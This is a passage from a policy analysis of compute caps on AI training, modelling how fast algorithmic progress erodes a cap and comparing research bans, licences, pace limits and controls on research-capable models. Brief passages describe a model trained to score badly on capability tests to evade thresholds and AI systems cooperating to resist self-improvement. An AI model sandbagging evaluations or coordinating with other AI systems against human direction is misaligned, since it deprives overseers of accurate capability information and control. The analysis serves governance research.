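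Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms do not let researchers run more of them. The note responds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This does not seem to prove the point in general, since research staff grew a great deal over the same years and may have made up for the loss. But it is evidence against the view that research needs staff and frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

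The dispute over ρ matters less for a cap than its prominence suggests. With ten times the labour, the pace would be between 1.8 and 3.2 times today's across the disputed values of ρ. The results differ widely only when labour grows a hundredfold or more. AI labour also runs on chips, so someone with a small cluster has to divide it between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

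### Would the research speed itself up?

Better AI systems could find better methods, which would produce still better systems. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that, without more hardware, algorithmic progress could be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computation in under a year. At that pace, an ability that now takes 500 times the permitted computation could be developed within the cap after about six and a half months.

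*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out how strong the loop must be to accelerate without growing inputs. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which the paper puts at about 1
- the response of research effort to AI ability, which is unknown
- the response of AI ability to efficiency, which it puts at about 6.5 when ability is measured on Epoch AI's index

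Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper's rough estimate for recent models is 9% a point, based on Anthropic staff's own report of a fourfold productivity gain, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still, but the paper also expects the gain per point to be rising.

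Neither calculation includes the way a cap interrupts this loop. A better method only yields a better AI researcher once somebody trains a model with it, and a model trained within the cap would at first be much weaker than the existing ones. If the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP, efficiency has to improve a hundredfold before a run of 10^24 can match it. At a threefold improvement each year, that takes 4.2 years. Distillation from the existing model could make it much faster, and at the sixtyfold catch-up rate it would take just over one year.

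Until then, the loop can work only through better software around the model, permitted post-training, and more efficient inference, which lets more copies run on the same chips. Some evidence suggests that extra copies soon run out of useful ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun in which agents found cheap improvements quickly but gained almost nothing after a few thousand dollars per run. Contributors estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. A frozen model might therefore produce a burst of progress that fades. However, one task is weak evidence, and an illegal training run above the cap would start the full loop again.

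### A formula for how long a cap holds

Let C be the computation that a dangerous ability takes today, and K the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor g a year at today's pace of research, and m is the pace under the agreement relative to today, then after t years the requirement is C / g^(mt). Setting this equal to K gives the time at which a legal run could produce the ability:

t = ln(C/K) / (m ln g)

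The MIRI draft sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP. For an ability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than the 10^26 that the largest runs have already passed, the requirement would have to fall 500-fold to fit under that cap. The three rates below are the published estimates of threefold for pre-training, sixfold across many benchmarks, and sixtyfold for catching up with existing models.

| Pace of research | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
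|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1: a ban on human research works and AI systems do not replace it | 57 years | 35 years | 15 years |
| m = 1: research continues as today | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| m = 2: AI systems more than replace the people | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 9 months |

The choice of m affects the time more than the choice of g. Raising g from threefold to sixtyfold progress divides the time by a little under four, while raising m from 0.1 to 2 divides it by twenty. This difference is the quantitative argument for restricting AI-performed research as well as human research.

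Neither value of m is a measurement. The low value is the upper end of Scher's informal guess that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. The high value is close to METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic. A capped world without expert staff or new chips might not reach that pace.

C is also uncertain. If it were actually 5 × 10^25, the cap would fail 2.1 years earlier at g = 3 and m = 1. Distillation or longer inference could also bring the ability within reach sooner than progress in training alone would.

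### Where the formula may mislead

Scher's guess concerns research effort, not the results that m measures. If research labour falls to 10% but chips remain available for experiments, the formula for Y gives a pace of 0.18 to 0.32 for the values of ρ in the table above. At g = 3, the cap would then last 18 to 31 years, instead of the 57 years it would last at m = 0.1. To lower m to 0.1 by removing labour alone, the ban would have to cut labour to between 1% and 5% of its original level. The remaining researchers would presumably keep the most promising projects, which would raise m further. Existing models could replace much of the lost labour, so a drafter who assumes m = 0.1 is also assuming that the restriction on AI-performed research works.

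Diminishing returns would make a cap weaken more slowly. The rates of progress in the formula come from years in which companies added researchers and chips very quickly, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses growth of about threefold a year for each. If ideas become harder to find as efficiency improves, m = 1 requires research effort to keep tripling every year, but a cap, together with frozen models and a fixed stock of chips, could hold that effort roughly constant.

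One can work out how much difference this makes. Let A be efficiency relative to today, and suppose that the growth rate of A is proportional to research effort and falls as A^(−β). To reproduce steady progress of g a year while effort triples, β has to be ln 3 / ln g. With constant effort, the time for a 500-fold improvement becomes

t = (500^β − 1) / (m ln 3)

For m = 1 this gives about 450 years at g = 3, 40 years at g = 6 and 3.9 years at g = 60. The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that progress grows only with the square root of effort, these fall to 39, 10 and 2.4 years. The numbers are no basis for setting a cap, but they show that diminishing returns could make a cap last far longer if past progress was slow for the effort put in, and only a little longer if it was fast. They also show that doubling the number of AI researchers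 once would not permanently double the pace. Keeping it doubled would require continually adding chips or improving the models.

Past progress may also owe a lot to the growing size of training runs. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the source of the threefold rate, tested for gains that depend on scale and left them out of their final model because they appeared negligible. The 2025 benchmark comparison by Ho and colleagues, which gives the sixfold rate, similarly assumes that an improvement saves the same share of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, however, finds that the largest innovations save a greater share in larger runs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that evidence implies that pre-training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and only 1.5-fold in small runs. With m = 1, a 500-fold improvement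 would take 6.8 years at the frontier rate and 15 years at the small-run rate.

Even those rates might not continue under a fixed cap. A modern transformer appears to gain about 63% a year over the LSTM, but only because the runs in the comparison keep getting larger. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its advantage stays at a factor of two, so the yearly gain is zero. Past measurements can therefore show exponential progress even when there was none at a fixed scale. Better data, which that paper's experiments did not test, would probably still bring some progress.

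AI systems might also improve only some parts of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half of the compute and AI can improve only one, even reducing that one's compute to zero would halve the total. To cut the total 500-fold, the part that AI cannot improve would have to use less than 0.2% of today's total. Progress would then come in spurts, stalling after a fast stretch until somebody improves the remaining part.

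Lastly, violators would not all have access to the same methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its innovations and data secret, so other developers could progress much more slowly than those at the frontier. A former frontier laboratory that breaks the rules would start with years of unpublished methods, while a small group elsewhere might first have to rediscover them. C therefore differs between violators, and a cap has to hold against the best-informed violator.

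### Lowering the cap to compensate

If the authority wants to keep the original 500-fold margin, it has to lower the cap by a factor of g^m every year.

| Pace of research | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1 | Cut by 10% a year | Cut by 16% a year | Cut by 34% a year |
| m = 1 | Divide by 3 | Divide by 6 | Divide by 60 |
| m = 2 | Divide by 9 | Divide by 36 | Divide by 3,600 |

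With m = 1, the cap after three years would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the threefold rate, 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate and 4.6 × 10^18 at the sixtyfold rate. The last figure is about a ninth of the compute it took to develop the transformer.

The rule would stop working in its present form well before that, once the cap fell to 10^22 FLOP, below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. With m = 1, the cap would reach that level after 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.1 years at g = 60. Lowering it further would have little effect unless the authority also monitored much smaller clusters. At g = 3, the cap would roughly equal GPT-2's training computation a little over six years after the start.

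The authority could instead leave the cap alone until the requirement had fallen close to it. In the example, this would avoid any change for 5.7 years at g = 3 and m = 1. But it would use up the whole margin for error, and the authority would have to judge when to act without being able to measure C. Lowering the cap early is safer, but each tenfold reduction adds only 2.1 years at the threefold rate, 1.3 years at the sixfold rate and under seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Setting m = 2 halves these gains.

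A lower cap might slow the research by ruling out larger tests and methods that need scale. The effect would probably be modest at first, because half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used little computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The example allows more time than that, except at the highest rates, because it starts with a 500-fold margin, which a cap set just below the dangerous level would not have.

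At the sixfold rate with m = 2, the authority would have to cut the cap by about a quarter every month. If restricting both human and AI-performed research reduced m to 0.1, the authority would only have to cut the cap by 16% once a year.

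## Choosing between a ban, a licence, a pace limit and control of the models

A drafter who wants to slow research done by AI systems can regulate the research itself, its speed, the models that do it, or the training runs that would use its results. Most published plans combine these options. MIRI's draft, for example, pairs its cap with restrictions on research and a list of approved training methods. The options rest on different assumptions about which models already exist and how much inspectors can see, so a rule that would have worked well in 2023 may have little effect now.

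### Lowering the cap and leaving research alone

The simplest policy is to have no special rule about research and to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. Nobody has to define efficiency research or inspect what people ask their models to do. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, this might work for several years.

Lowering the cap works much less well if AI systems speed up the research. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and AI systems double that pace, MIRI's cap would have to fall a hundredfold in about 15 months, and the authority would then need to monitor much smaller clusters. Each cut would also forbid more harmless training runs.

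*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closest to endorsing this policy. It suggests that if governments stopped the production of AI chips early enough, they might delay dangerous AI by decades without restricting algorithmic research, because the necessary hardware may not exist yet. This depends on a large gap between the existing stock of chips and what a dangerous model requires. New data centres and better training methods both narrow that gap.

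### Banning the research

The same paper proposes that governments identify and prohibit dangerous lines of algorithmic research, and that developers write the prohibition into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, but is meant to do so as narrowly as possible so that people can still build safe, specialised AI.

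The advantage of a ban is that violations are easy to recognise once found. An inspector who discovers an agent testing data filters for a general-purpose model doesn't have to work out whether the agent has permission or has exceeded it, and whistleblowers have a definite violation to report.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for handling AI development, would ban only what AI systems do. Under its condition "No AIs improving AIs", they could not play a major role in AI research. The blogger starship006 (2024) objects that nobody could draw the line between major and minor contributions. The plan allows an AI system to correct typos or write trivial functions, but many programmers let an assistant write a whole function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time an assistant must save before its contribution is major. The blogger expects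 any boundary to be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful.

This objection is a good reason to apply the same ban to people and AI systems. If the research is illegal no matter who does it, inspectors never have to measure how much of it the AI system did. They still have to decide which research is illegal, which is itself difficult.

A ban also works only if the authority can see most of the inference that could be used for research. If a violator has the weights of a research-capable model and an undeclared cluster, the ban adds a penalty but does very little to increase the chance of detection. It would still stop the open, well-funded work at large companies, which probably produces most of the progress.

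### Licensing the research under supervision

A licence lets approved organisations do some of the research while inspectors watch. Scher separates controlled research, which is monitored under an agreement, from banned research. Licensed organisations could have to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Medical research already works this way, though slowly, and Scher thinks automated review could be much faster. He also admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

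*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests further conditions that would suit a licence. A licence could require developers to monitor their automated research closely, let outside auditors evaluate models before internal use, and run certain research systems on isolated networks. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so these ideas have some support inside the companies that would need the licences.

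Licensing keeps skilled researchers in known workplaces and lets the authority learn what current models can do. It also allows work that most people would want to continue, such as safety research. However, licensed research can weaken the cap. If a supervised laboratory discovers a way to train models with a third of the computation, violators can use the method once it leaks. A licence for efficiency research is therefore hard to justify under a cap unless the results stay secret.

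Under a compute cap, publishing an efficient training method gives it to everyone with a hidden cluster. The authority could keep training methods confidential and publish only what licensed systems can do and how they behave. This conflicts with a popular idea for supervising AI development. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for publishing frontier research so that outsiders can learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. That makes sense when governments want development to continue under close scrutiny.

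### An exemption for safety research

Most drafters would want to exempt alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A halt is supposed to give researchers time for this work, and AI systems could do much of it.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show why an exemption is difficult. In April 2026, these Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers in studying how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one.

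An operator could turn these agents into efficiency researchers mainly by changing the score they try to raise, for example to a small model's accuracy after a fixed amount of computation. The agents, the chips and most of the software could stay the same. Efficiency research might even be easier to automate than safety research, because accuracy per FLOP is simple to measure, while many safety questions have no agreed score.

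The results can also serve both purposes. A method that gets a strong model to perform well with only weak supervision reduces the need for experts to write correct answers. That helps people oversee systems they cannot fully check and helps a developer train a better model on cheaper data.

An exemption based on stated purpose would be very weak, since anyone could call their work safety research. A licence for named projects would be stronger. The authority could approve the question, the scoring program and the size of the models, and inspectors could check that the agents optimise only the approved score. Approved projects would still produce useful efficiency methods as by-products, and open-ended projects without a fixed score would need closer human supervision. Refusing any exemption would avoid these problems but give up a lot of safety research. The value of that research depends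 on whether its results carry over to large models, and Anthropic's results did not carry over cleanly.

### Limiting the pace of automated development

A pace limit allows AI systems to do the research but restricts how quickly it can advance. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the letter, the world currently lacks such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signatories want to prepare for future coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down now. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

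Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want outside help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stop. A laboratory or country that slows down alone falls behind.

The main argument for a pace limit comes from Chan and colleagues, who calculate from estimates of past AI progress that once AI systems do all of the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that returns to research effort stay at their historical level and that no other bottleneck appears, and they stress how uncertain both assumptions are. If the calculation is even roughly right, governments would have no time to react to one generation of models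 before the next arrived. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and they want the rules ready in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research so that progress continues at closer to its historical pace, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

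Limiting research to its historical pace would not preserve a compute cap for long. In the earlier example of an ability that needs 500 times the permitted computation, research at today's pace would bring the ability under the cap within six years, even at the slowest rate of progress, threefold a year. To make the cap last 14 years, until about 2040, the limit would have to hold research to about 40% of today's pace if progress is now threefold a year, 25% if it is sixfold and 11% if it is sixtyfold. A pace limit suits governments that want to keep training new models under supervision better than those that want to stop training them.

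A pace limit also requires a way to measure the pace. A limit on benchmark scores would be easy to get around, because a developer could keep its best model secret or train it to score badly. Limiting the computation each company uses for research seems more practical. If AI systems do nearly all the work, both the researchers and their experiments run on chips. In the formula above for the pace of research, cutting both by the same factor cuts the pace by that factor, whatever the value of ρ, so the rule avoids the dispute over whether labour can replace experiments. The authority would still have to tighten the limit as inference came to need less computation, since the same chips could then run more AI researchers.

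The harder problem is that if the agreement broke down, the parties would still have research-capable models and large clusters, and could go back to full speed at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the plan addresses this by letting each side quickly destroy the other's computers. American data centres would be in Mongolia, Chinese ones would be in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working without regular messages from the other. Forethought worries that detecting a violation might take several days, and that by then the intelligence explosion could be finished, or the violator could have copied out its weights and methods. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic objection, that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. A treaty that limits the pace of research needs someone to decide what is too fast, and a way to settle disagreements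 between Washington and Beijing.

### Keeping research-capable models from being built or run

Barnett would prefer that nobody train the models at all. He counts any system that can substantially help to develop catastrophically dangerous AI as catastrophically dangerous too, and concludes that never training such a system is far easier than controlling every small cluster that could run it for as long as a copy exists. He adds that nobody can currently prove to a rival government that they have deleted every copy. Companies may also be especially tempted to build research models, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can help make weapons.

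In Scher's example, a rule might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The blunt limit on code has the advantage of applying before training, without anyone having to predict what the model will be able to do. It would have to cover later training as well, or a developer could add the coding skill afterwards. The tests are less reliable because, as Scher notes, no one can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and better software can later improve the performance of a model that passed.

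The rule would also be expensive, because coding is one of the most valuable uses of AI and a model that is bad at programming would be worth much less to most businesses. Governments could instead let chips run only models from an approved list, which might include strong coding models if their developers could reliably remove or block their research skills. According to Scher, all the methods for doing that still have serious problems.

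Whether this option is still available depends on what counts as research-capable. The best models of late 2026 can already search for better training methods on small models, so it is too late to prevent that ability. Current agents seem to lack the judgement to choose promising directions by themselves, so it may still be possible to prevent models that have it. A compute cap helps by blocking the large training runs most likely to produce such models.

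Governments could also restrict existing models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, so a government can evidently take a commercial model out of service when the company keeps the weights, but not once people have downloaded them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models would achieve little unless an agreement quickly stopped new open models from being released.

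### Barring only the leading laboratory

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggested a rule for people who want to slow recursive self-improvement. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would keep access (Howard, 2026). Howard argues that this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing and would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He was criticising Anthropic for doing the opposite with its newest model.

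Howard thinks people should open up recursive self-improvement and democratise it as much as possible. He does not want a slowdown, and his point was that a company calling for restraint should start with itself.

The frontier could still advance under his rule. Suppose laboratory A has the best model and B is close behind. B may use A's model for its research, and if it overtakes A, the frontier has moved. B then has to stop, but A may now use B's model, so the two can keep overtaking each other. The rule would prevent this only if the leader were so far ahead that rivals could not pass it even by using its model. The leader could also continue with its second-best model, or keep a stronger model secret to avoid the top rank.

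Under a compute cap, giving everyone else access to the best available model is the greater problem, because many more people could use it for efficiency research and any of them could find a method that weakens the cap. Howard's rule is better suited to preventing one company from pulling ahead than to slowing AI progress in general. It usefully requires whoever calls for the restriction to give up the most, and a licensing scheme could do the same by binding the leading laboratories and government programmes first.

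### Would a restriction concentrate power?

Every option except a simple cap requires someone to decide who may use powerful models for what. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The risk is greatest with licences, because officials must choose among applicants. It is smaller with a ban that covers everyone, though a government could still break its own ban in secret.

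Leaving this research unrestricted could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink the others, and that an intelligence explosion could give someone that ability. A company that automated its research first might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is a good argument for some restriction, but a badly designed restriction could concentrate power as well. A drafter can reduce that risk by applying the same limits to military laboratories, publishing every licence, and requiring more than one country to approve exceptions.

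### Lost benefits and public opposition

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI research could bring medical treatments and other technologies forward by years or decades. A restriction would delay them. Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Only people who already think the risks are large will find that persuasive. A more practical answer is that existing models would keep running and could still help with medicine, science and ordinary software. The losses would come mainly from not building better general models.

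Those losses also affect whether a restriction is politically possible. starship006 expects laboratories to push hard against any rule that interferes with their main work, and Barnett thinks opposition will grow as people come to depend on AI. A restriction would be easier to pass if it left ordinary inference alone, and public anger about lost jobs might also help. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows that many people inside the industry would support preparations for a slowdown, but the signatories asked only for tools, so the letter is not evidence that they would accept a ban.

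### Are there fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems?

Watching human researchers closely enough to enforce a ban would be very intrusive. Scher claims that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections, and cites Mark and Scher's analysis of American law, *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They conclude that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, will not protect language models as speakers in their own right, but it probably does protect what people create with them.

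The advantage is therefore largest when agents work without a person directing them. A record of an agent's work also contains its supervisor's instructions, and perhaps a customer's private data. Current models often still need a human supervisor, so monitoring the AI system usually means monitoring a person as well.

Mark and Scher also think the government could probably require approval before a company trains or releases a model, if Congress passed a new law. Classifying research to prevent its publication would be presumptively unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. These legal differences favour control of the models, and they make secrecy over licensed results legally risky in the United States unless laboratories agree to it.

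### Would AI systems decline to improve themselves?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives a reason to think the problem may be smaller than it looks. The standard argument is that highly capable AI threatens people because its goals may differ from theirs. Salib argues that an improved AI system would threaten its unimproved original in the same way. For example, an AI system that makes paper clips might build a more capable one to collect steel, and the new system could then dismantle the first one's hardware for its metal.

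Whether this deters a system depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that can improve itself and recognise the danger, but cannot yet solve alignment, has reason to stop. Salib thinks this order is more likely than the dangerous one, in which a system can improve itself before it recognises the risk. He also argues that AI systems could resist an arms race together, since some game theory results suggest they can cooperate more easily than people. He predicts that progress would level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if the choice were left to the AI systems.

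For a drafter, the weakness of this argument is that AI systems mostly do research because people tell them to. An agent given a training script and a score can look for improvements without planning to replace itself. Claude already leads about a quarter of the work of building its own successors at Anthropic, so any reluctance it has is evidently not stopping the work. If a future model did refuse, its developer could try to train the refusal away or use a different model. Salib thinks his argument should shift regulators' attention towards other dangers, such as people misusing AI, and does not take it as a reason to avoid regulation.

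### What AI researchers think of the risk and the rules

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six mentioned the concentration of power.

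The participants were much less united about what to do. Field and colleagues asked them about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. Opinions were split, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. One participant said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without unacceptable surveillance. Timing was another worry, because a limit imposed too early could block useful work and one imposed too late would achieve nothing.

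Almost all of them favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked directly. Transparency would help with any of the rules above. Scher and colleagues also want to start with it and build up to a full agreement. But reporting does not slow research, so transparency alone would not protect a cap.

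The interviews would be stronger evidence if the sample were more representative. Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. People who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk. Researchers at frontier companies took rapid self-improvement more seriously than academics did, so a different mix of participants could have changed the totals. The interviews also took place before the models of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

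### Which conditions favour each form

A ban on efficiency research by people and AI systems, with licences for named safety projects, looks like the best starting point in late 2026 for a government that wants a compute cap to last. It should come with a halt to training and releasing more research-capable models, because the ban becomes much harder to enforce once anyone can download them. A pace limit makes more sense for governments that cannot agree to stop the research.

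| Form of rule | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Lower the cap over time | Efficiency improves slowly, AI systems add little to the pace, and the cap starts far below the dangerous level |
| Ban restricted research | The ban covers people too, and inspectors can see nearly all the computers that could run a research-capable model |
| License research under supervision | Few organisations have research-capable models, results can stay secret, and the same terms bind government laboratories |
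| Limit the pace | Governments want development to continue, all major rivals take part, and inspectors can measure research computation and detect a breach within days |
| Keep research-capable models from being built or run | No such model exists yet, or a few companies hold all the weights, and tests can identify dangerous models reliably |
| Bar only the leading laboratory | One laboratory is so far ahead that rivals cannot overtake it even with its model, and the ranking includes unreleased models |

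## Defining the prohibited research

A government that bans efficiency research needs a definition that researchers can apply before they start a project and inspectors can apply afterwards. The definition can be based on the result of the research, the share of the work an AI system does, the ability of the model, or the amount of inference used.

These rules would treat the earlier example of the data filter differently. Suppose a programmer asks a research-capable model for a stricter filter on training text, and overnight the model finds one that lets a small language model learn as much from half the text. A rule about results would prohibit the filter even if the programmer had found it alone. A rule about the AI system's share of the research would prohibit it only because the model did most of the work. Under a rule about ability, the filter's legality would depend on which model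 the programmer chose, and under a rule about inference, it would depend on how much computation the model used overnight.

### Four places to draw the line

| Line | What it covers | What it misses | Evidence an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Any method that lowers training computation, whoever finds it | Attempts that fail, and gains too small to notice one at a time | The method, and training runs that compare it with the old one |
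| AI system's share of the work | Projects that agents mostly run | The same discovery by a person, or by an agent whose supervisor takes the credit | Full records of who proposed, wrote and ran what |
| Model's ability | Any use of a strong model for AI research | Weaker models with better software, and models that hide their ability | Test results, and proof of which model the chips ran |
| Amount of inference | Large automated projects of any kind | A small project with a good idea | Meter readings from the chips |

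For a compute cap, the result of the research matters most, because a better filter weakens the cap equally whoever found it. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a precedent for drawing the line this way. It restricts all data on making atomic weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private company by accident, until officials decide it is safe to publish.

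A rule that prohibits only successful results is flawed because nobody knows the result of an experiment in advance. An agent could lawfully run 999 failed experiments and break the law only when the thousandth succeeded. The clause therefore has to cover attempts, and inspectors have to judge each experiment's purpose. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA faced a similar problem, and their guidelines ruled out particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The equivalent in AI would be an experiment that trains two language models with equal computation to see which method works better. An inspector can recognise such an experiment from its code without knowing its result.

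A rule limiting the AI system's share of the work requires proof of who did what. The maintainers of the open-source game engine Bevy voted to ban all AI-generated contributions, then found that they could not enforce the ban fairly or reliably. They could sometimes recognise AI-written prose, but rarely with good enough evidence. A regulator could demand records that volunteers cannot, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions a standard that the software company Cursor has proposed for labelling AI-generated code. But people and models produce much of the output together, and a violator would leave the labels off. The automation levels from 0 to 5 would be just as easy to get around. A company could drop from level 4 to level 3 by having somebody direct every step, and might lose little speed.

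Developers already use thresholds based on ability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many of them have safety policies that name autonomous AI research as a risk. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and Anthropic's threshold is met when two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happen in one. These are reasonable triggers for a company's own precautions, but a court could hardly apply them. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but its baseline is 2024 and 2025, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

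A fixed test would be clearer, but a developer could train a model to do badly on it to stay below the threshold. The main advantage of a rule about a model's ability is that inspectors only have to identify which model is running, without reading users' requests. Such a rule therefore suits a list of approved models better than a definition of research.

A rule about the amount of inference intrudes even less, because an inspector only has to read a meter. But the inspector can learn very little about the content from the amount. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision used about $18,000 of computation, and a large company may spend more than that in a day answering its customers. A limit low enough to stop the agents would stop much of the ordinary use that a cap is supposed to leave alone. Some policy experts want more of that use. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises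 proposals from the think tank IFP that would help governments shift computation and talent towards inference and new applications. Meter readings are more useful for deciding where to inspect than for enforcing a limit.

### Article VIII in two versions

*Article VIII* of the draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines restricted research by its subject and likely result. It lists five kinds:

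- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their abilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use"
- training methods that spread the work over separate locations or suit consumer hardware
- research into approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office, the Research Controls division, then classifies every restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent banned research and may not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

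The article never mentions research done by AI systems, but does not exempt it. It requires governments to prevent banned research by "any entity" in their territory. A programmer who sets an agent to work on a data filter is at least supervising the research, and a company that rents out the chips is hosting it. The article does not make clear whether that company is responsible if it does not know what the agent is doing.

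The article does not specify which restricted research is controlled and which is banned. The division decides, and it can change the definitions through a procedure elsewhere in the treaty. It could therefore add a distinction, such as allowing people to do small efficiency studies under monitoring but banning the same studies when an AI agent runs them. But researchers cannot tell from the treaty whether a project is a crime. A fair system would have to publish the current classification before punishing anyone.

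Scher and colleagues' paper contains a narrower version of the same article. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Other approaches to AI no longer have a separate category, so a harmless project outside machine learning is legal. This version also drops the phrase about deployment and use, and its first category covers only training methods. It does not mention research performed by AI either. The drafters thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence much through inference, but that judgement would be hard to defend in late 2026.

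The narrower wording protects more harmless work, but it covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" for building such systems, which leaves a loophole for small improvements. If an agent finds 22 changes that each save 5% of the training computation, no single change is dramatic, but together they save more than two thirds, about as much as a year of progress at the threefold rate. Existing agents seem best at this kind of steady, small improvement. The commentary by Scher and colleagues is closer than the article to what a cap needs. It says the ban has to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train, and it includes algorithms for inference.

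### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path* defines prohibited AI research by how much of the work an AI system does, and it bars AI systems from playing a major role. The rule is meant to keep the feedback loop of AI improving AI slow enough for people to supervise, and to prevent anyone from using AI to exceed the plan's other limits.

The plan's example of a major role is a language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters. Most AI-assisted research falls between that and correcting typos. starship006 would call it trivial to write a function that runs a hyperparameter search, which tries many training settings to find the best ones. Someone else could reasonably call the same search a way of improving AI.

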